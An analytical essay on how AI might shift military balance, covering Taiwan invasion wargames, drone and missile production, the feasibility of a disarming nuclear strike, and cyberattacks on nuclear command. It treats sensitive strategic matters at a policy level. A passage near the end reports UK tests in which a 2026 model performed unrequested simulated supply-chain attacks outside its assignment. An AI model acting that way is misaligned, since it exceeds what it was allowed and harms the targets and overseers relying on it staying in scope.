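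### Mass production of missiles and drones

Aschenbrenner also predicts robot factories that turn out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Current production is far below that. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days and may have used over half their stock of four important missile types. They fired about 1,100 JASSM-ERs, 30 per cent of the number the 2023 wargame had assumed for that year. CSIS estimates that restoring stocks of seven key munitions to their pre-war levels, which were already too low for a war with China, will take one to four years.

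Extra money would take years to produce more missiles. The first missile in an order used to arrive about two years after the contract, but the wait has recently grown to three years or more. The rest of the order takes another year. CSIS puts the whole process, including budget approval, at about 52 months. Even if AI made it four times faster, an order would still take 13 months, while the decisive phase of the invasion would last only a few weeks. So both sides would fight that phase mostly with weapons they already had. Faster production would matter more in the years before a war, or in a stalemate or long blockade.

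Factories can make cheap drones sooner and in larger numbers than missiles like the JASSM. The American LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone, costs about $35,000, so 74 of them cost about as much as one $2.6 million JASSM. Each can fly roughly 500 miles, several times the width of the Taiwan Strait. Their 40-pound warheads weigh almost 3,000 pounds in total, compared with 1,000 pounds for the missile's warhead. But a single drone is unlikely to sink a large ship, so the drones would be better suited to attacking parked aircraft and radars. According to CSIS, American forces fired some of these drones at Iran but had too few to launch attacks as large as Iran's own or Russia's attacks on Ukraine with its Shahed copies.

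Defending against cheap drones is expensive without equally cheap interceptors. CSIS found that the United States had too few of these interceptors in the Iran war, so it also used guns and air-to-air missiles, and some of the missiles cost about $1 million each. AI could help cheap interceptors find their targets, but a country would still have to manufacture them in large numbers.

Fearon credits cheap drones with helping Ukraine hold back Russian advances. But the small drones vital to Ukraine, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, have a range of only about 20 miles, and the Taiwan Strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest point. Taiwan could use such drones against troops on its beaches from the first day, but China would first have to bring its own across the strait. Ukraine also receives supplies overland, whereas China could isolate Taiwan for weeks or months. Taiwan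 would therefore need to have most of its drones before the war began.

In another operation, in 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked aircraft on their airfields. This would worry the United States more, because its crowded bases in Japan could be vulnerable to a similar attack.

A production race would not necessarily favour the country with the better AI. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it would start with more factories and suppliers. American plans to expand production of more advanced weapons also take years. Lockheed Martin intends to raise its annual output of the latest Patriot interceptors from 600 to 2,000 by 2030. Fearon thinks AI's most important military effect may be to make one country's arms industry far more efficient than any other's. He adds that this requires thousands of decisions by people and organisations with competing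 interests, which a clever design does not reconcile.

### Faster planning

In the games that favoured China, the United States lost between 90 and 774 aircraft, a spread that Cancian and colleagues attribute mainly to strategy. Unlike cautious teams, aggressive teams rushed reinforcements to bases near Taiwan, where Chinese missiles destroyed them. Software that warned a commander about this mistake could save hundreds of aircraft.

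China would probably gain less. Under the most likely assumptions, even a sound Chinese strategy slowed but did not prevent the destruction of the landing fleet. An AI planner might find a strategy that the human players missed, but it would have the same ships and ports.

Taiwan could benefit from faster decisions because delays in moving its troops helped China expand its foothold, especially in the thinly defended south. Planning software needs computers and communications that keep working under attack. Those are quicker to provide than ships or missile factories, but officers would have to practise with the software and learn when to overrule it, and the troops would still need usable roads.

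No planner can fully predict an opponent. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses between routes of attack by tossing a coin in private. An AI could not know the result in advance, though it might detect the preparations once the general gave his orders.

### Does better technology favour the defender?

Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defender in a conventional war if more than one state has it. AI would improve surveillance and make weapons more accurate, and attackers must expose themselves by crossing open ground to take territory. They can fire at the defenders to keep them under cover, but he sees no reason why AI should improve that fire more than the defenders' fire at moving troops.

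The Taiwan Strait suits his argument because an invasion fleet could not hide there. But Taiwan's defenders would sometimes have to move too. In the invasion games, China destroyed every American or Japanese surface ship that approached the island. In a blockade, Taiwan's supporters would have to bring slow merchant ships through waters China was watching, so better surveillance could help China.

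The argument is also weaker if only one side has the technology. In the game where Taiwan fought alone, its missile launchers sank 34 Chinese ships in ten days before they ran out of missiles or China destroyed them. If China could find every launcher on the first day, most of those ships would survive. Taiwan's troops would also be in danger, because they have to move towards the beaches to contain a landing. China would then need fewer soldiers and less time, though American submarines and bombers could still attack the fleet. If only the United States had the better surveillance, it could sink the fleet sooner and lose fewer aircraft on the ground.

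Robot factories are a more serious challenge to Fearon's argument. If defenders destroy three attacking vehicles for each one they lose, an attacker with ten times as many can still win. At sea, American ships in the games faced so many missiles that they ran out of interceptors, even though the interceptors worked very well. An attacker with enough cheap missiles and boats could overwhelm defenders with better weapons in the same way.

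A tenfold advantage would take time to build. Aschenbrenner thinks that growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and that the leader's economy would far exceed its rivals' within a decade at most. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would take about three years to double its size relative to a rival growing at 5 per cent, and nearly eleven years to increase it tenfold. Arms production could grow faster if the government moved factories and workers out of civilian industry. But the rival would probably notice, and could build up its own defences or start the war before the gap became too large.

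An invader would also have to unload what it produced. At Gallipoli in 1915, British forces landed only 300 to 400 tons of supplies a day, about a fiftieth of China's initial capacity in the wargame. Slow unloading on the beaches limited them more than a shortage of boats. Cancian and colleagues therefore think more small civilian craft would help China little until it captured a port. Ground robots might need less food and water than soldiers, but they would still need ammunition, spare parts and power.

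### What the winner could demand

China's nuclear weapons would limit what the United States could do with a conventional victory. The United States could defeat the landing and keep Taiwan autonomous, but trying to overthrow the Chinese government or occupy part of the mainland would give China's leaders much more reason to use nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* suggests that even a limited defeat could be dangerous if China's leaders thought it threatened the Communist Party's rule. It concludes that "total victory was unachievable" and that the United States should offer China a way to end the war without humiliation.

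American nuclear superiority did not remove the problem. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* notes that this superiority played no part in the Chinese teams' decisions about deterrence in those games.

An AI lead that shortened the war might reduce the danger of escalation. Participants in the two invasion games that most favoured the defenders thought China might be least likely to escalate in those games, because it lost quickly and had few troops ashore to rescue. CNAS (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, finds that a long war would make limited nuclear use more attractive to China. But a quick defeat could still threaten the Party's rule, and the means of achieving it might provoke China. In an earlier CNAS exercise, described in CNAS (2023), the Chinese team used a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam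 after American attacks on the mainland.

The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* is more optimistic that a nuclear war could stay limited. Its exercise introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into a war in 2030, and the participants judged that the two countries could avoid a large-scale exchange. But it found that the limited nuclear war might be long and indecisive, so neither side could count on nuclear weapons to reverse a failing campaign.

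The danger of escalation also limits how the United States could use its AI. In half of the games that favoured China, American teams struck air bases on the mainland and destroyed between 66 and 748 aircraft. Better targeting with AI could make such strikes more effective, but Cancian and colleagues advise planners not to rely on them, because the president might refuse permission to bomb a nuclear power.

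A victorious China would face limits too. It might keep Taiwan if the United States would rather lose the island than risk a nuclear war, but attacking American territory would still be unsafe. Fearon thinks AI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, but would not make large conquests from such an opponent much easier. The United States could also keep fighting at sea or rebuild its forces for another attempt, and China would have to hold an island whose economy the invasion had wrecked.

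## A disarming strike on Russia or China: finding and destroying the weapons

China's nuclear weapons would limit an American victory in a war over Taiwan. To remove that limit, the United States would have to destroy the weapons before China could use them. A disarming strike on Russia would have to destroy even more weapons. The attacker could also try to block launch orders or shoot down the surviving missiles, but each weapon the strike missed would make both harder.

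### The Russian and Chinese forces

Russia and China keep long-range nuclear missiles in underground silos, on submarines and on mobile launchers, which are heavy trucks that each carry and fire one missile. Both countries also have bombers.

| Weapons | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | 112 | About 350 new silos, not all of them filled, plus some older ones |
| Missiles on mobile launchers | 198 | Part of a group of about 140 that also includes the missiles in older silos |
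| Missile submarines | 13, with 208 missiles | 6, with 72 missiles |
| Bombers | 58 | About 20 |
| Warheads | About 1,530 on deployed launchers | 601 assigned to the forces, mostly in storage |

Most of the Russian figures come from *Current status*, a January 2026 estimate on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts 58 bombers, and its other totals differ slightly, at about 330 land-based missiles and 12 submarines. The Chinese land-based missile counts come from the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, and the submarine and bomber numbers are common estimates from 2025. China's three new silo fields have room for up to 320 missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Pentagon has reported missiles in only about 100 of those silos.

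China also keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only about 34 were on missiles in January 2026, but calls this figure very uncertain.

These totals leave out shorter-range weapons, which could still destroy cities in allied countries. Russia may soon be able to store some of them in Belarus, where a nuclear storage site appears to be almost finished (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026*).

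### How many launchers would survive

Suppose an attacker targets 300 launchers and has a 0.95 probability of destroying each one. On average, 15 survive. Russia's land-based missiles carry about three warheads each, so those 15 could deliver about 45. The chance that none survives is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.99965 (the 300th root of 0.9) for each launcher, or one failure in about 2,850 attempts.

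| Probability of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors out of 300 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 0.99 | 3 | 5 per cent |
| 0.999 | 0.3 | 74 per cent |
| 0.99965 | 0.1 | 90 per cent |

Firing more warheads at a launcher makes up for warheads that fail, but not for being wrong about where the launcher is. If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher in a known position, two independent warheads have a 99 per cent chance. But if the attacker has the right position only 95 per cent of the time, firing more warheads at that position can't raise the chance of destroying the launcher above 95 per cent.

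How many surviving weapons an attacker could accept is a political question. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes two views. Most academics who study the subject think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US government policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. An attacker that could tolerate up to five surviving launchers, perhaps because it trusted its missile defences, would need only about a 0.99 probability of destroying each launcher to have a 90 per cent chance of success.

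These calculations assume that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of what happens to the others. In a real attack, many failures would have a common cause. A software error could give the attacker the wrong location for every launcher of one type, or a leak could prompt the defender to move all its launchers out of their bases the night before. Common causes leave the average at 15 survivors but make the actual number much more variable. In the extreme case, where all 300 launchers share the same fate, there is a 95 per cent chance that none survives and a 5 per cent chance that they all do.

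In a less extreme and more realistic example, there is a 90 per cent chance that the plan stays secret and works as designed, in which case it destroys each launcher with probability 0.9999. Otherwise the target gets a warning, and the attack destroys only half the launchers. The overall probability of destroying any given launcher is still 0.95, but the chance that none survives is now 87 per cent instead of one in five million, and there is a 10 per cent chance that about 150 survive.

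So multiplying the probabilities exaggerates how hard a completely successful strike would be and hides the risk of a disastrous failure. Having several types of weapon protects the defender, because a mistake about mobile launchers would not affect the attacker's chance of finding a submarine. If the attacker had independent 87 per cent chances of destroying all the silos, all the mobile launchers and all the submarines, its chance of destroying all three groups would be only 66 per cent.

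### Silos and bombers

Silos are easy to find because satellites can photograph them during construction and they never move. They are difficult to destroy because they are hardened, so a warhead must land almost on top of one before its missile launches. Bombers sit on known airfields and are much easier to destroy. But crews can take off at short notice, and in a crisis a government can spread its bombers over more airfields or keep some in the air. AI would do little to help find either silos or bombers, though it could improve the attacking missiles' guidance and help plan an operation with hundreds of targets.

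The best-known plan for a disarming strike is in *The End of MAD?* (2006), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger Govind Pimpale, summarises the plan.

Lieber and Press assumed an American surprise attack while Russia was at low alert. They counted 799 fixed targets, including silos, the bases of mobile launchers, airfields and other military sites, and calculated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to destroy them. The United States would secretly increase the number of submarines at sea by keeping some out late while others left on schedule. Missiles from these submarines would hit the airfields and the mobile launchers' bases first. Submarine missiles, cruise missiles and bombers would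 attack the silos, followed a few minutes later by missiles launched from the United States. Lieber and Press expected Russia's leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand the attack and respond, and by then most of their weapons would be destroyed.

Russia was much weaker in 2006 than it is today, and its early-warning radars now have full coverage. The United States also deploys only about 1,770 warheads, some 1,100 fewer than the plan requires, although more accurate missiles would reduce the number needed. China, with 601 warheads, could not attempt anything similar against Russia. Pimpale adds that the preparations would take months and involve both the air force and the navy, and that Russian satellites would probably notice the United States readying most of its bombers.

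Aiming two warheads at each of China's 350 new silos would take 700 warheads, even if most of the silos were empty. Unless the attacker knows which ones hold missiles, the empty silos serve as decoys.

In a second paper, from 2017, Lieber and Press argued that better accuracy had made attacks on nuclear forces much more practical. Some short- and medium-range missiles now land within 50 metres of their target half the time, which is close enough to destroy a silo with a 5-kiloton warhead. Pimpale calculates that with an error of 10 to 15 metres, a 0.3-kiloton warhead would be enough. Smaller warheads would also produce less fallout. A 1986 study of an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads estimated between 2.2 and 14.9 million deaths from fallout alone. Pimpale thinks tiny warheads could reduce the deaths from a whole strike to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more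 willing to order one. But a smaller warhead leaves less room for error, so the attacker would have to be very sure of its missiles' guidance.

The defender's main answer is launch on warning, firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast could reach targets 3,000 kilometres inland in about 10 minutes. In that time the defender would have to detect the launch, tell its leaders, get a decision, send the order and fire. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable information about a massive air and missile attack, and a Chinese military document also describes launching before the enemy's warheads explode. Pimpale suspects that in practice leaders would often wait for at least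 one explosion, because early-warning systems have produced several false alarms.

If Kristensen and colleagues are roughly right that China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, most of its arsenal could not be launched on warning of a surprise attack. The attacker would still have to find and destroy the storage sites before China could move the warheads. China could fix much of this weakness by mounting more warheads in peacetime, which would take no new technology.

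### Mobile launchers

The search for Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991 is the main precedent for hunting mobile missiles. It produced no confirmed kills even though the Coalition controlled the air over a largely open desert, partly because the launchers could hide again soon after firing. An attack on Russia or China would begin without control of the air and would have to find nearly every launcher within minutes. But sensors are far better now than in 1991, and Iraq had already moved its launchers out of their bases when the search began.

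That last difference could be decisive. Pimpale writes that Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrison and send them out only in a crisis. In garrison, the launchers are no harder to find than a silo and much easier to destroy. Outsiders can even count the garages, which Kristensen and colleagues used to estimate that China has about 28 launchers for its DF-41 missile. But the defender can solve this problem cheaply too. If Russia kept one launcher in ten on the road, about 20 would escape an attack that destroyed every garrison.

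To find mobile launchers, an attacker would rely mainly on synthetic aperture radar, which combines many radar pulses from a moving satellite into a detailed image and works at night and through cloud. Radar satellites now pass over a given area about once every 30 minutes, so a launcher driving at 30 miles an hour could be 15 miles away by the next pass. With enough satellites, there would be no gap between passes. In 2028, the United States plans to launch the first of a new group of satellites designed to track moving vehicles. Pimpale thinks a country could build a continuous tracking network with today's technology.

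AI would help most with analyzing the images. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can examine, and that China displays its launchers in parades, which provides pictures for training recognition software. In most public models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. If software reduces that area by nine-tenths, the attacker needs far fewer warheads.

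The defender's countermeasures are mostly simple. Launcher crews can drive faster, hide under bridges or use valleys that the radar can't see into. Decoys could exhaust the attacker's arsenal. If Russia gave each of its 198 mobile launchers four convincing decoys, the United States would face 990 possible targets. Aiming two warheads at each would take 1,980 warheads, more than the United States now deploys.

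Tunnels would be harder for the attacker to deal with. The defender could make them by covering roads with fine metal mesh, which blocks radar, and fabric, which blocks cameras. Pimpale estimates that a defender could do this on remote government roads within weeks or months. The attacker might then detect exhaust gases with laser-equipped satellites, though nobody has yet built any sensitive enough to find a single truck. The defender could respond by sealing the tunnels and filtering the air, or by running the launchers on electricity. Pimpale thinks the attacker would still benefit somewhat, because the defender would have turned a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one. But the launchers might well survive, and destroying a few hundred miles of tunnel would take many more warheads than destroying a truck.

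### Submarines

Russian missile submarines carry about 42 warheads on average, so missing one leaves as many warheads intact as missing 14 land-based missiles. Some designs can carry many more, and Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200, enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

Submarines are easy targets in port but hard to find at sea. Water blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies depend on sound, which the ocean distorts and masks with background noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. Active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo, can find even a silent submarine, but only within about 50 to 100 kilometres. One ship could search 3,000 to 12,000 square miles at a time. Covering ten million square miles of ocean would take roughly 800 to 3,300 ships, and each ship's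 sonar would reveal its position.

The United States was once much better at tracking submarines than these figures suggest. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range, so American microphones on the seabed could detect them. Ships, aircraft and other submarines then followed them. In the 1980s, longer-range missiles allowed the Soviet Union to keep its submarines in "bastions", defended waters near its own coast. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet later claimed that his forces had still known where all of them were. Pimpale thinks the United States has probably lost this ability. He quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the navy could not count on finding Chinese missile submarines at the start of a crisis, and Russia's are quieter.

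Several newer methods might help, but all of them have serious limits:

- Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine on the surface, mainly if it is shallow or fast.
- Lasers on satellites can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud or sea ice.
- Magnetic sensors can detect a steel hull, but the signal weakens with the cube of the distance. In 2017 China developed one with a reported range of six kilometres.
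- Underwater drones could follow a submarine after another sensor had found it, but quiet ones don't have enough power for long voyages.

AI could improve the processing of these signals, let drones operate without human control, and speed up sensor design. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large AI lead could build the necessary network in two to four years, while a new submarine design would take at least five to seven.

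Finding a submarine also helps little if the information is old. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a modern submarine within 2.25 miles, an area of about 16 square miles. After half an hour, a submarine travelling at 10 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 100 square miles, which would take at least seven depth charges to cover. After an hour, it would take at least 26. An attacker therefore needs to track a mobile force nearly continuously until the moment of attack.

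Defenders could send submarines on slower, deeper patrols or use drones that play recordings of submarine noise. Russian and Chinese submarines could also pass close to friendly warships, which would listen for anything following the submarines. Russia could hide submarines under Arctic ice. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon mentions the stranger idea of putting missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, where enemy ships and submarines can't follow.

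Experts disagree about whether new technology will help the hunter or the hider more. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones favour the hunter. Tom Stefanick, who examined the technologies in more detail in 2025, expected missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Pimpale replies that Stefanick may be right if both sides advance at a similar speed, but that one side might use AI to get many years ahead.

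### Combining the data

No single sensor would find everything, so the attacker would have to combine data from thousands of them. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that this task may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work needed for a reliable answer grows so quickly with the size of the problem that even an extremely powerful computer could not finish it. Fearon supports the argument and says it rests on results in theoretical computer science. Geist thinks even quantum computers might not help.

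If a satellite detects 10 similar trucks and another detects 10 trucks a few minutes later, there are about 3.6 million ways of matching the first set to the second. With 20 trucks in each set, there are about 2.4 billion billion. Computers can find the best match between two sets without trying every combination, but no known method is always fast for three or more sets.

In practice, software often finds good answers to problems that are intractable in theory, partly because most combinations are absurd, such as one in which a truck crosses a mountain range in five minutes. Geist's argument therefore doesn't rule out finding most of the launchers. It is more convincing as an argument against finding nearly all of them, because the defender can keep making the problem harder with decoys and other deception. More computing power also can't make up for missing data, such as the position of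 a submarine that no sensor has detected. Winter-Levy thinks the technical problems are very hard but isn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

### Pimpale's case for the mid-2030s

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the high cost of finding and destroying nuclear weapons has protected them more than physical limits have. In his scenario, set between 2032 and 2038, either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI. The leading country's systems can do most programming and routine office work, but they need not be superintelligent. He considers whether a strike would be technically possible and mostly leaves aside whether a government would order it.

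Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, even without better robots. The leader could then afford huge networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices for silos and submarines. He describes this using the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. The rival can keep up by building more $1 million missiles if each costs the leader $10 million to counter, but not if each costs $100,000 to counter. He estimates that the leader could be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a large enough lead.

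Pimpale's evidence that AI could make hardware cheaper comes partly from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. He thinks AI could automate most of this work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent was the cost of making and launching the products.

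These figures don't imply a tenfold reduction. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale's partial answer is that component prices also include a lot of engineering. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, while its parts may cost only a few thousand. But research is already a small share of the price of anything a company makes in very large numbers, and his plan needs many satellites and interceptors. He accepts that mass production is one of the main uncertainties, because much of the necessary knowledge is in experienced workers' heads rather than in documents that an AI could learn from.

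### No full test is possible

Fearon's main objection is that he doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success. This would apply even if all the hardware worked and was affordable. A strike has thousands of uncertain steps, nobody can rehearse it against the real target, and the target will be trying to deceive the attacker. Better simulations might help, but it would be hard to know whether they were more accurate or just misleading.

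The attacker would need about 8,500 realistic trials in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that its chance of destroying each launcher was at least 99.965 per cent. Those trials would also have to reproduce any error that could affect many launchers at once.

An attacker could test some parts of the plan by searching for its own submarines, firing missiles at replica silos and checking its tracking of foreign launchers against other intelligence. But it could not easily measure how many foreign submarines it was missing, since it wouldn't know where to look for them. Success in peacetime also would not prove that the system would work after the rival jammed the satellites or changed its routines.

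Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who was interviewed with Winter-Levy, asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system was accurate and had detected every Chinese deception, and then launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. In the example with an 87 per cent chance of complete success, the formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that the gain would have to be worth at least a seventh of the loss from a failed strike. If failure left Russia with 150 launchers, that loss could include most large American cities.

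Fearon accepts that AI could still make a first strike more likely to succeed. He thinks a planned attack in peacetime is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

### Would the defender have time to adapt?

Many of these objections assume that the defender can respond to each new threat. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that nuclear deterrence has survived partly because weapons improved slowly. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first if it had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union depended on bombers. An AI that advanced military research by decades in a few years could create a similar situation.

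Winter-Levy agrees that such windows are possible. He says the outcome depends on whether AI progress produces a usable advantage faster than rivals can adapt. New software for analysing existing satellite data would be especially dangerous, because the rival might not know it existed. The rival's launchers could then be in garrison, its submarines in port and, in China's case, its warheads in storage when the attack began.

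This is a good reply to the claim that countermeasures will always arrive in time, but it supports only part of Pimpale's plan. A surprise attack would catch mobile launchers before they disperse, but the attacker would still have to find the submarines already at sea, which is the hardest part of the search. The large satellite and drone networks that might find them would take years to build and would be hard to hide.

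Pimpale's plan also depends on missile defence to stop the weapons that the strike misses. He admits that a country couldn't disguise tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Once a rival saw them, it could send out its launchers and submarines long before the system was complete. An attacker that builds a strong defence therefore probably loses the advantage of surprise, but without that defence it has to destroy almost everything in the first strike. It might get both if the rival misunderstood the purpose of the interceptors or reacted too slowly, but Russia and China already suspect that American missile defences are meant to stop the weapons that survive a first strike.

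Gaining a lead in AI quickly would help less against low-tech countermeasures. China could mount warheads on its missiles, and Russia could keep more of its missile trucks on the road, without advanced AI. Both would first have to recognise the danger, then accept higher costs and a greater risk of accidents.

The two countries might also differ in how long they could keep adapting. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. It describes Russia as more vulnerable in the long run because Russia has little ability to compete in AI. But the essay still considers it unlikely that a strike alone would destroy Russia's weapons. It predicts that Russia will lose its position mainly through economic decline, which would leave it with little besides its nuclear arsenal.

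## Stopping the retaliation: cyberattack on nuclear command and missile defence

A nuclear strike that misses some of a rival's weapons could still count as a disarming strike if the rival never fires them or they never reach their targets. The attacker could try to cut the surviving forces off from the leaders who would order them to fire, or shoot down whatever they launch. A cyberattack on nuclear command is mostly a software problem, whereas missile defence also takes an enormous amount of hardware.

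### What nuclear command and control has to do

Nuclear command and control must get the leaders' order to the forces, even during an attack, and it must stop anyone from firing without an order. Measures that help with one of these tasks often make the other harder.

To retaliate, a state must detect the attack, then choose a response, then send an order with codes that prove it is genuine. Pimpale points out that an attacker that slows one of these steps slows the whole retaliation.

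The equipment is far more spread out than the sequence suggests. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, the American system consists of more than 250 separate systems on the ground, in space, under the sea and in the air. Some forces are much easier to cut off than others. Buried cables can connect silos to their commanders, and adding more is cheap. Mobile launchers depend more on satellites and radio. Submarines are the hardest for commanders to reach, because only very low radio frequencies penetrate seawater, and the large transmitters that send them are easy targets. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could probably delay orders to submarines and mobile launchers but might not be able to isolate silos at all.

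### What a cyberattack could achieve

The AI "wonder weapon" Mitre describes would deliver a "splendid first cyber strike". Nuclear strategists use "splendid first strike" for an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Mitre asks what the US government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. He does not claim that such a model could disable a nuclear arsenal.

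Nuclear weapons themselves are hard to hack because they are not connected to a network, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. The first nuclear bombs contained no computers, and missiles can still run on technology that engineers in the 1950s would have recognised. Goldstein and Salib consider the systems that transmit launch orders a more plausible target.

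Disabling those systems would leave the weapons and their crews unharmed. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon therefore expects the effect to be temporary, and says the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons physically or overthrow the government. The value of a cyberattack depends on what the attacker can do before the defender restores contact. Pimpale thinks even an extra 15 to 30 minutes would matter against silos and garrisons, whose positions are known. But the attacker would have to keep a submarine at sea out of contact until finding it, which could take days or weeks.

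An attacker could also leave the communications working and make leaders doubt what they hear. The Modern War Institute's article describes AI that inserts fake images into satellite feeds or imitates people in the nuclear chain of command. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but he expects AI to find weaknesses that an attacker could use to cause confusion and delay. A president who has just seen the warning computers malfunction might wait for the first explosion before responding, and by then many of the silos could be destroyed.

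Killing the leaders would also delay retaliation while officers confirmed the deaths and authority passed to someone else. Pimpale roughly guesses that this would take about ten minutes. But it would also remove the people who could surrender. A government that had lost most of its weapons but few of its cities might prefer to negotiate, and the attacker would want somebody in the capital who could do so.

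### Isolation, backups and advance orders

Fearon mainly proposes defending against cyberattack by isolating nuclear systems from outside networks much more strictly than states do now. For the radio links that have to remain, he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver would hold. Even a superintelligence could not work out a truly random code that existed only on paper, though a spy could photograph it.

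Malware can reach computers with no internet connection, as the Stuxnet worm did when it damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Such computers still need new software and spare parts, which people have to bring in. Much nuclear command software is also old and probably full of weaknesses. But an attacker cannot easily probe it without being noticed, and the defender can repair any weakness it discovers, so the attacker would not know for certain on the day of the strike that its way in still worked.

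Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the staff. He adds that if such an AI existed, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five biggest problems.

Backup channels make an attack harder because the attacker has to block all the channels at once. If it has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of five independent channels, it has a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five (0.9⁵). With ten channels, the chance falls to 35 per cent. The channels are independent only if they don't share software, suppliers or staff, so a government gains little from a backup that has the same flaw as the original.

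A state can also decide in advance what should happen if contact is lost. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" to tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. Past American presidents gave some military officers limited authority to use nuclear weapons. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority to officers in a bunker if an attack has cut off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

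Cutting a country's nuclear communications can cause the retaliation that the attacker was trying to prevent. Goldstein and Salib describe a "dead hand" that would launch a country's missiles unless somebody sent a coded message at regular intervals to stop it. Even where people make the decision, a long silence from the capital is evidence that a war has begun. An attacker might therefore do better with a short, confusing disruption than with a complete blackout, but that would leave less time to destroy the weapons.

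Delegated authority is dangerous for the defender too, because it makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A government would delegate only if it feared an attack on its command system more than a mistake by its own officers or machines.

### Cyber tests of 2026 models

AI models became much better at cyberattack in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the level above "High". The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack against simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so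 in 6.3 per cent.

A supply-chain attack compromises software or equipment before it reaches the target, which makes it one of the few ways into an isolated network. But the 29.2 per cent figure combines how often Astra attempted an attack with how often it succeeded, and the targets were simulated, so it doesn't estimate the chance of breaking into a nuclear command system. Such a system may run on old or specially built equipment that outsiders can't practise on. Somebody would have to install the malicious software, which would then have to stay hidden for months and work at a precise moment without instructions from outside. It would also have to defeat the backup channels.

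OpenAI's designation is a company's classification of how dangerous its model could be in general, so it doesn't settle the question either. Both results are better evidence for AI-enabled attacks on ordinary military and civilian networks. Defenders can use similar models to find and repair their own weaknesses, although a country with worse AI would probably miss some weaknesses that its rival could find.

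### How many warheads would get through

Suppose 15 launchers survive the first strike and each fires a missile carrying three warheads. The attacker then has to stop 45 warheads.

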